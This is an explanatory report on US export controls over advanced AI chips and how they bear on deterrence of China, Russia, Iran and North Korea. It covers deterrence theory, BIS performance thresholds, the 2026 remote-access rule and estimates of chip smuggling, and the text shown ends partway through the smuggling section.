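# US Export Controls and Deterrence Toward China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in the Age of Advanced AI

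## What are export controls and deterrence, and why are these four states grouped together?

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before goods, software or technology can go to a foreign country or person. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. Deterrence is an attempt to dissuade another state from doing something by making it expect to end up worse off if it does. The United States applies export controls to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and it hopes the lead in artificial intelligence that these controls protect will help deter all four.

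Controls on AI are recent. In October 2022 BIS restricted the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how later rules extended to countries through which chips might be diverted, and eventually to trained AI models. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, 2026), the controls are meant to constrain both the military and the commercial systems of potential adversaries. Commercial systems matter because the same chip can serve a shopping site or an air force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who saw in the early chip rules "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime", by analogy with the rules that limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

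### Why the controls centre on chips

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well, and whoever holds the weights can then run the model. Training with more compute has fairly consistently produced better models. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, estimate that the largest current models took more than ten billion times as much compute to build as the largest models of 2010. Since autumn 2024, developers have also had models use compute to reason before answering, which immediately improved results on many hard problems. A country short of chips therefore has trouble building strong models and running them for many users or on many tasks at the same time.

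How much this adds to national power is less certain. Pruet and colleagues leave open whether compute will become a decisive resource for states, and they wrote in February 2026 that AI output at national scale had not yet changed the foundations of any country's power. OpenAI, which published the paper, buys enormous amounts of compute and has an interest in governments regarding it as strategic, but the paper is more cautious on this point than that interest would suggest.

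Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, and a government could in principle try to restrict any of these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out why chips are the easier target:

- Large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it.
- A chip is a physical object, and a seller can refuse to hand it over. An algorithm in a published paper is available to everyone, and anyone with access to a file of weights can copy it.
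- Engineers can measure processing power, which lets regulators write a threshold into law.
- A handful of firms dominate the design of AI chips, their fabrication and the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. A few governments acting together can reach all of them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that chip controls depend on several abilities that they do not provide: checking who uses a chip after its sale, noticing when a third country passes it on, and stopping a banned buyer from renting the same computing capacity elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) observes that the controls may slow the training of the next Chinese model, but they cannot keep a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

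### Denial, punishment and assurance

The vocabulary of deterrence comes from the early Cold War, when American strategists had to explain how weapons that nobody wanted to use could prevent attacks. The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed, from deterrence by punishment, which discourages it by threatening retaliation. Mines and anti-ship missiles along a coast deter an invasion fleet by denial, while a threat to bomb the invader's cities or freeze its foreign reserves is deterrence by punishment.

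Deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment have different weaknesses, which Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* compares in a table drawn from Snyder's 1959 work. With denial, an attacker can be fairly sure that the defender will resist on the spot and can estimate its own losses from public information, but those losses are comparatively low. Punishment threatens far more damage but is less believable, since the state that carries it out may suffer retaliation. Snyder conceded that the line between the two is not absolutely sharp, because troops who hold a border also punish the attacker by killing its soldiers.

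The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Art of Commitment* (1966) that a threat deters only if it comes with assurance, a credible promise that a state which holds back will not be harmed anyway. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other side also understands the unspoken "And if you stop I won't". In his view, strategists neglect assurance because in ordinary deterrence it usually goes without saying and is confirmed over time, as the intruder stays back and nobody shoots. Assurance matters most when a state fears a surprise attack. A government that expects to be attacked whatever it does has a reason to strike first, so a threat meant to restrain it can lead it to attack sooner.

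### The deterrence inequality

One line of algebra holds these ideas together. A state that is considering some forbidden act holds back when

**sG − pC < V**

Here *s* is the chance that the act succeeds, and *G* is what the state gains if it does. The chance of punishment is *p*, and *C* is what the state loses if punished. *V* is the value the state expects from its future if it does not act. The chances run from 0 to 1, and the other terms are measured in the same unit of value.

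The numbers in this example and in the table are invented. A state could seize an island worth 100 to it (*G*) and thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of success (*s* = 0.6). It sees a 50 per cent chance of punishment (*p* = 0.5), which would mean a loss of 60 (*C*), and it values peace at 20 (*V*). The attack is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 30, which is more than 20, so deterrence fails. The table changes one number at a time from this starting point.

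| Change | sG − pC | V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 − 30 = 30 | 20 | Attacks |
| Denial: better defences cut *s* to 0.4 | 40 − 30 = 10 | 20 | Holds back |
| Punishment: a heavier penalty raises *C* to 90 | 60 − 45 = 15 | 20 | Holds back |
| Assurance: a believable promise raises *V* to 35 | 60 − 30 = 30 | 35 | Holds back |
| No assurance: the state expects the same penalty even if it holds back | 60 − 30 = 30 | 20 − 30 = −10 | Attacks |

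The last row illustrates Schelling's point. If punishment will come whether or not the attack happens, the expected penalty appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out. Attacking is then better than holding back by 40, the same as with no threat, and a larger penalty would not change that difference.

Denial thus works mainly on *s*, punishment on *p* and *C*, and assurance on *V*. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao 2019) makes a similar division. In its formal model, military resources that a defender devotes to denial raise the chance of countering the aggression, while those it devotes to punishment raise the aggressor's costs. An older formula by the political scientist Alexander George, which Yamashita reproduces, uses a single probability, so that the aggressor either collects its gain or suffers retaliation. It therefore cannot represent an attack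 that succeeds and still draws punishment, as when a state takes territory and then lives under sanctions for years. It also gives peace no value of its own, and without *V* it has no place for assurance.

Each term stands for what the target state believes, which may not be true. The political scientist Robert Jervis collected cases in which deterrence failed because of this difference. Japan's leaders in 1941 were sure that the United States would fight after Pearl Harbor, so *p* was close to 1. But Jervis writes in *Deterrence and Perception* that many of them expected a limited war that would end in a settlement, so they badly misjudged *C*. Theodore Roosevelt made a different mistake when he warned both sides of a Cuban civil conflict that he would send in troops if they raided American property. Both factions expected to gain from the intervention he had meant as a cost, so they began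 harassing Americans.

Nobody can measure these quantities for a real government, and leaders do not actually multiply them. The inequality is still useful for checking claims, because anyone who says that a policy deters should be able to name the term it changes.

### Restricting capability and deterring conduct

Chip controls and deterrence work on different things, though policy speeches often mention them together as if one were a form of the other. Snyder, in a passage Yamashita quotes, says that defence reduces an enemy's capability to do harm, whereas deterrence works on its intentions. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling drew a similar line between brute force, which overcomes an opponent's strength without needing its cooperation, and coercion, which leaves the opponent able to act but gives it a reason not to.

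Schelling's prison example shows why the difference matters in practice. If prison is meant to keep criminals off the streets, it succeeds when many are locked up, but if it is meant to frighten people into obeying the law, it succeeds when few are. The same distinction applies to export controls. A chip ban meant to restrict a country's capability works when few chips get through, while the threat of a ban works when Washington never has to impose it.

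Most of the chip rules are restrictions in this sense. They apply to China whether or not it threatens Taiwan or breaks into American computer networks, and a penalty already in force gives a state no new reason to change its conduct. The United States could turn the rules into coercion by offering to lift them in return for a specific change of conduct, or by keeping a harsher measure in reserve. Schelling noted that the difference between restriction and coercion often lies in the intent and only partly in the instrument. Using one ban for both purposes is hard, because Washington must be willing to lift the ban to bargain with it, and that willingness makes it an unreliable limit on a rival's capability.

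A restriction can still affect deterrence indirectly. If a chip shortage makes a rival's forces less capable, *s* falls. But *V* may fall too, because a state that expects to drop further behind every year has less to gain by waiting. The number of chips kept out of China is some evidence about its capability, but by itself it is no evidence about what Beijing has decided not to do.

### The four states

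China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are all in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, and US rules on advanced technology are especially strict toward that group. The list also includes other countries, such as Belarus and Myanmar, so it does not fully explain the grouping. The four are also grouped for strategic reasons. US intelligence assessments have for years treated them as the main state adversaries of the United States, and some of them have helped each other in war. Iran has supplied drones and North Korea has sent soldiers for Russia's war against Ukraine.

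| | Nuclear status | AI industry | Foreign chips | Position under US rules, beyond D:5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Nuclear-armed | Large, with laboratories that compete internationally | Dependent for the most advanced chips, with a growing industry of its own | Controls on selected technology; much ordinary trade continues |
| Russia | Nuclear-armed, with one of the two largest arsenals | Modest; strongest in battlefield software | Heavily dependent | Broad controls on technology since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 |
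| Iran | No known nuclear weapon; has enriched uranium far beyond the needs of ordinary power reactors | Small | Heavily dependent | Near-total embargo |
| North Korea | Nuclear-armed; first test in 2006 | Very small | Heavily dependent | Near-total embargo |

Of the four states, only China is a peer of the United States in AI, though chips are its weak point. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes it as the main American competitor, and Chinese developers have released powerful open-weight models, which anyone may download, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3. In *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, a student project for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) name US chip controls as a key limit on China's military AI. They also call this bottleneck "clearly transient", citing efforts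 to bring 70 per cent of the semiconductor value chain into China by 2028. That figure is a target, and China could meet it while still importing the 30 per cent that is hardest to make.

Russia has taken a different approach. Grantland and colleagues describe software built for specific tasks in the war against Ukraine, such as Glaz, which extracts coordinates from drone video, and Groza, which calculates firing data. Such tools need far less compute than a frontier language model, so a ban on the fastest chips affects them less. Iran and North Korea have no developer that competes with the leading American or Chinese laboratories, so the pressing question for them is what they can do with models that others have built.

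Nuclear status can affect *p* in the inequality. CNA, an American defence research organisation, has described the danger that a nuclear-armed state may believe its arsenal protects it from American retaliation and so feel freer to use conventional force or sponsor terrorism. That concern applies to China, Russia and North Korea. China and Russia are also widely thought to have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack.

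The legal differences affect how much pressure the United States can still apply through trade. It is still deciding what to sell to China, and it can threaten to stop whatever it does sell. In January 2026, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, it moved some advanced chips, in the class of Nvidia's H200 and below, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for eligible buyers. American sales to Iran and North Korea are close to nothing, so Washington has very little left to withdraw.

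## What do the US rules on AI chips forbid?

The chip rules make it illegal to move certain goods without a licence. They do not ban training AI models, even in China. BIS sets out the rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it will go, who will use it and for what purpose. Companies have adapted to each version of the rules, and BIS has usually responded by adding more restrictions.

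| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking tools for China |
| October 2023 | New performance test; licences for many more countries, and for Chinese-headquartered firms wherever they operate |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory; wider reach over foreign-made tools |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that BIS never enforced; new checks for chip factories |
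| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips going to China |
| November 2026 | Controls on renting chips in foreign data centres; formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule |

The 2022 rules broke with earlier practice. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* (2022) explains that export controls since the Cold War had mostly covered weapons and the specialised goods needed to make them, and that allied governments had coordinated these controls. The United States imposed the 2022 rules alone, against one country, China, and on commercial goods several steps removed from any weapon. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had said shortly before that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

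### How BIS measures a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Engineers count that as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Manufacturers usually include the doubling in their advertised speeds, so TPP is the advertised trillions of operations per second times the number of bits.

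The formula multiplies speed by bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of 15,832. Without the adjustment, a manufacturer could change a chip's score by quoting its speed in a different format. If a chip's formats give different scores, the highest one counts.

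The second measure relates that figure to the amount of silicon:

**Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area**

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Its applicable area, measured in square millimetres, is the part made with the three-dimensional transistors used in modern manufacturing processes. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) gives the thresholds that BIS adopted in October 2023. A chip is controlled if it meets any one row of the table.

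| Legal category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, the stricter | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, the lighter | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The density threshold keeps a designer from avoiding the controls by dividing a powerful chip into weaker ones. If a company cut an H100 into four equal parts, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 line. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would be unchanged, far above 5.92.

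### Why the H100 is controlled and the H20 was not

The 2022 test for controlled chips combined processing power with the speed of a chip's links to other chips. It covered the H100, so Nvidia made a version for China, the H800, with the same processing power but slower links. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). As Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes, the new test replaced link speed with performance density. It covered both the H800 and the H100.

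Nvidia then designed the H20. The calculation below uses Nvidia's peak speeds and the H100's die area of 814 square millimetres, which chip analysts generally assume the H20 shares.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | 989.5 | 148 |
| TPP (speed × 16) | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Performance density (TPP ÷ 814) | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Result under the 2023 thresholds | 3A090.a on both tests | Outside both categories |

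The H20's TPP is 32 points below 2,400, and its density is a little under 3.2. It has 15 per cent of the H100's processing power on the same area of silicon, a design that makes commercial sense only because of where BIS set these thresholds.

The H20 fetches data from memory faster than the H100, at about 4 terabytes per second against 3.35, but TPP does not measure this. Memory speed is often the bottleneck when a trained model generates text, so the H20 was more useful for running models than its TPP suggested. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a licence for China, citing its memory and link speeds, but it relented that summer. BIS can impose such a requirement on a single company without rewriting the thresholds, so a firm that designs a chip to comply with them has no guarantee that it can sell it.

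### Who needs a licence, and how BIS decides

Exporting a chip in the stricter category to Macau or any country in Group D:5 requires a licence. Since November 2023, the requirement has also covered exports to any company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in one of those places. Exporting the chip to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Ireland therefore requires a licence, even though exporting to Ireland does not in itself require one. BIS repeated this in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

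The 2023 rules also added licence requirements for countries through which chips might reach China, for a total of 43. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) lists Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among them. Exporters had to notify BIS before shipping chips just below the main thresholds, a range lawyers call a grey zone.

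BIS can approve exports that require a licence, but it applies a presumption of denial to direct sales to D:5 countries, meaning that it refuses unless the applicant gives it a strong reason to approve. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes one exception, for weaker chips going to China or Macau. There is no such exception for Russia, Iran or North Korea.

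BIS created the exception in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The exception covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, so BIS now takes into account memory bandwidth, which had made the H20 attractive. The H200 qualifies, though it has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the 2023 threshold, and faster memory. The B200, from Nvidia's next generation, does not qualify because its TPP is about 36,000.

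Case-by-case review comes with conditions:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, with enough supply for American customers.
- Making chips for China must not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
- Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, measured in total TPP.
- The buyer must show adequate security procedures.
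- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chip to confirm its performance.

The supply conditions protect American buyers. The half-share cap also limits how much China can receive, but that limit rises with American demand. Testing can reveal that a chip is more powerful than its label states, but not who uses it later. Testing also brings chips made in Taiwan into the United States, where the government can tax them. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government introduced, in parallel, a tariff on chips of the same performance. Even a licensed sale depends on Beijing allowing Chinese companies to buy the chips.

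### How US law reaches chips made abroad

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and a server containing them can travel from Taiwan to Malaysia without touching the United States. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* describes the two main ways US law still applies to that server.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product falls under the EAR if American content makes up at least 25 per cent of it, or 10 per cent for sanctioned destinations. The foreign direct product rule goes much further and covers goods with no American parts, if they are the direct product of controlled American technology or software, or come from a plant that depends on American equipment. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* stresses that this is unusual, because the item may never have entered the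 United States and American jurisdiction rests entirely on how it was designed or made.

Nearly all advanced chips meet that test, because factories everywhere use American design software and machines. The version for AI chips applies worldwide, and a controlled chip remains controlled when it is built into a foreign server.

BIS cannot send inspectors into a Taiwanese factory on its own authority. Foreign firms mostly comply because they need American technology and BIS can cut them off by putting them on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. This threat is strongest against large firms that buy from the United States every year and weak against a trading company set up last month.

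### Chipmaking tools and memory

The 2022 rules also covered equipment for making advanced chips, because a ban on finished chips would achieve little for long if China could buy the machines to make its own. They also limited what American citizens could do for Chinese factories that make advanced chips. An American engineer could need a licence to service a machine there even if it contained nothing American. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) extended the list of controlled equipment, apparently to match restrictions that Japan and the Netherlands had adopted. Several of the leading toolmakers are based in those two countries, including ASML, the Dutch company that dominates advanced lithography.

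In December 2024 BIS added two direct product rules that extend its controls on foreign-made chipmaking tools. One restricts certain machines for every D:5 country and Macau. The other covers nearly all remaining controlled tools, but only when they are for particular Entity List companies that BIS links to advanced chip production. Either rule can apply if a machine contains a single American chip, and BIS told exporters to presume that every machine does. That presumption would extend the rules to virtually every chipmaking tool in the world, but they exempt companies from some allied countries. Much of the control therefore depends on what the Japanese and Dutch governments decide to enforce.

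The same package added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls, under the label 3A090.c, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes. HBM consists of memory chips stacked vertically and placed beside the processor, so data travels only a short distance. The control covers stacks with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this. Nearly all leading AI processors need HBM, and in 2024 two South Korean companies and one American company made almost all of it. The control therefore also affects Chinese processors, because a factory in Shanghai may be able to make a processor but lack the memory for it. HBM already built into a finished processor falls under the rules for that processor, which is why an H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM could be exported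 to China.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the rental gap

By the end of 2024, Chinese companies could not lawfully import H100s but could apparently rent them in Malaysia. In its last days, the Biden administration responded with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, and added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s.

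Chip companies and several allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this as discarding a working rule before having a replacement. For the next eighteen months, no rule expressly stopped a foreign data centre from renting restricted chips to Chinese companies. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had meanwhile become some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. According to the article, much of that demand came from data centres built to serve Chinese customers, and some of the chips probably went on to China.

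### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS collects comments, which it will do until 19 January 2027. The rule uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the official term, but it covers the same chips.

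The new section, 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the sender knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips involved. For the H100 the conversion is:

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips**

That would fill 95 standard eight-chip servers. With newer hardware, fewer chips reach the limit. National Law Review calculates it at 334 B200s, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks.

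A limit of about 750 H100s is low compared with the data centres of 2026, but it still allows substantial training runs. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. The same training would take about five months on 757 of these chips, just under the limit, if the work divided perfectly among them. Training one of the strongest models of 2026 on that many chips would be impractical.

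An operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's chips among several buildings. Sites count together if a network lets them share work as a single resource, and a digital link is enough. A Chinese developer might have more success renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, because the threshold applies to each data centre or linked group. However, to train one large model on all of those chips, the developer would have to connect them, which might make the sites count as linked. Running a finished model for many users needs no such connection, so the rule may restrict training models more than running them.

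#### A second test for small data centres

BIS also maintains that its 2023 rule on companies headquartered in China already covered some rentals. That rule requires a licence for chips shipped "for an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS reads those words to include chips shipped to a data centre where such a company bought the chips or remotely uses more than half of the total computing capacity. This test has no minimum size. The hypothetical cases below show how the two tests apply.

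| H100s in the data centre | Rented to one Chinese firm | Aggregate TPP rented | Share of capacity | Licence needed under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | 60% | The 2023 rule, as BIS reads it |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | 10% | The November 2026 rule |
| 10,000 | 700 | 11.1 million | 7% | Neither |

#### What sellers and data centres must check

"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that a forbidden use is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. The seller must obtain the data centre's records of its checks on customers, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use until the seller resolves the doubt.

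The checks cover the clients of the company named on the contract as well as the company itself. A Swiss company that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese client counts as providing that client with access, and a company that supplies the client with finished models may count too.

The obligation also continues after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for European customers and later rents more than the permitted amount to a Chinese customer, BIS treats this as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original import. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have from 19 November 2026 until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they wish to continue. BIS will judge applications case by case, with no presumption of denial, so in practice the rule could work as a ban or as a registration system.

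There is one exemption, for "commercial recommender systems", tools used only to rank or suggest products and content, as an online shop or a video app does. It does not cover anything that generates new text, images or code, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Katten found a contradiction between the body of the rule, which exempts these systems, and a passage in the introduction, which requires their operators to have a licence after 90 days. Such systems can use large numbers of chips, so the difference is expensive for the companies that run them.

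The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. Chips installed in Virginia have not left the country, so on National Law Review's reading a Chinese company could still rent them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that American companies running data centres abroad get no general exemption. This distinction between domestic and foreign data centres is odd if the aim is to keep computing power from Chinese developers, though American authorities can demand records more easily from a data centre in Virginia than from one in Johor.

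### The newly licensed countries

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of customer or use. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher there. When reviewing each application, it will take into account American security interests, the country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list. According to the Federal Register text, governments that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and other penalties.

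Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from the licence requirement if the supplier reports the product, quantity and end users of every transaction each month. An American cloud company in Johor can therefore keep buying without a licence, while its Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. BIS may find American companies easier to supervise, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage.

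Law firms' summaries disagree about the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight list it as a newly licensed destination, with an exception for approved entities, but it is not among the five diversion-risk countries on the November list in the Federal Register text. An earlier change probably explains the difference. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that in July the Commerce Department had exempted the Emirati government and approved companies, including the Abu Dhabi firm G42, from licence requirements for advanced chips. Both accounts would fit if everyone else in the country needs a licence. The Emirates would then have its own terms and would not be a sixth country on the November list.

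### Chips designed in one country and made in another

A Chinese company can also try to design its own processor and have a foreign chip factory, or foundry, make it. The foundry sees the circuit but relies on others to tell it what the finished product will do. Since January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has required foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless the designer is approved or authorised, or someone trustworthy attests to the finished chip's characteristics.

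The November rule removes or narrows several of those ways out for designers from China, the other D-group countries covered and the five newly licensed countries. It also affects Israel, a friendly country. Holland & Knight note that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so any without individual approval face immediate disruption.

### May BIS regulate computing as a service?

For years BIS told cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The advice made legal sense, since a customer in Shanghai who uses a chip in Singapore receives results while the chip stays in Singapore. An industry grew up relying on BIS's early opinions on cloud services, although Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*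 cautions that they answered particular companies' questions and were never a full set of rules.

BIS had supported a change in the law, which WilmerHale see as a reason to doubt its authority, since an agency would be unlikely to ask for a power it already had. The Remote Access Security Act would expressly let BIS control remote access to technologies such as AI chips. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026 (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law by 18 November, three days after BIS announced its rule. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the bill must start again if it has not passed by then.

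The best reply is that the rule still controls chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate transfers within a foreign country, which it defines to include changes in an item's end use. BIS has long required licences for otherwise ordinary goods when the buyer intends to use them for a missile or a chemical weapon. It can argue that it may likewise restrict chips based on who will use them. BIS's support for the bill is also weaker evidence against this authority than it seems, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they have.

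That argument works well for new shipments, where the seller plainly exports something, but less well for a data centre that lawfully received its chips in 2024 and has rented them to the same Chinese customer ever since, because neither the use nor the user has changed. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not say which existing prohibition such a centre would break by continuing without a licence. The penalty named in the rule is "future export restrictions", which may be enough to deter a company that has to buy new chips every few years.

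BIS's claim that the "for an entity" wording has covered majority remote users since 2023 is harder to defend. BIS invites companies that read the wording otherwise to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions contestable, and National Law Review ridicules them. These firms advise the companies that would have to pay, so they have reason to favour the narrower reading. But "for an entity" does not obviously describe a customer who rents remote access to chips, and BIS had published advice that supported the narrower reading. Its guidance of May 2026 also told bona fide data-centre operators who were complying with the EAR that they need not stop using their chips "until further notice".

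A court may not settle the matter soon, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary procedure by which companies challenge regulations. A judge might first consider the question when BIS penalises a company and the company contests the penalty. BIS has said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement between agencies. Data centres with large Chinese customers have until 17 February to decide whether to apply for a licence, end the contracts or risk losing their supply of chips.

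## How do restricted chips still get through, and can they be traced?

A licensing rule applies when a chip is sold or shipped, but the chip works just as well after it is resold. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers buy Nvidia's AI chips from Nvidia itself and some from server builders such as Super Micro or Dell. Others buy through a handful of large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world, so the manufacturer may know only the first buyer.

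Until November 2026, a company generally needed no licence to send an H100 to Malaysia or Singapore, so an exporter's paperwork could be in order with either country as the destination. Sending the same chip on to China required a licence, but American customs officers have no power to stop a shipment that starts in Malaysia or Singapore. Once the chip is in China, reselling it is legal.

BIS can fine a foreign reseller who sends a chip to China without a licence, but an arrest usually depends on another government's help. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a later diversion only if they knew of it or ignored clear warning signs.

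### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Nobody has counted them. Researchers extrapolate from cases that journalists and prosecutors have uncovered, and their ranges are very wide.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, gave an early estimate of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate came from a computer simulation that repeatedly drew random values for uncertain quantities, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed to hold implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

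An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended the CNAS estimate through 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, produced the most detailed estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026). Both estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the total speed of a mixture of chips.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
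| CNAS, as Epoch AI reports it | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch's median would be about a third of all the AI computing capacity in China. Its researchers estimated it in two ways. In the first, they added up the chips alleged to have left the legitimate supply chain, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, one involving people linked to Super Micro and the other the Singaporean company Megaspeed, make up nearly nine-tenths of that total. The researchers then lowered the total to allow for false reports and chips that never reached China, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

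The last adjustment, for undetected diversion, affects the estimate most. Epoch assumed that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. If every allegation were true, the total would be about 350,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2.8 million at 10 per cent.

For the second estimate, the researchers multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. This gave a median of about 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 for the first. Epoch's dealer model and ChinaTalk's estimate both follow the CNAS model, so the three rows of the table are not independent measurements, and the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

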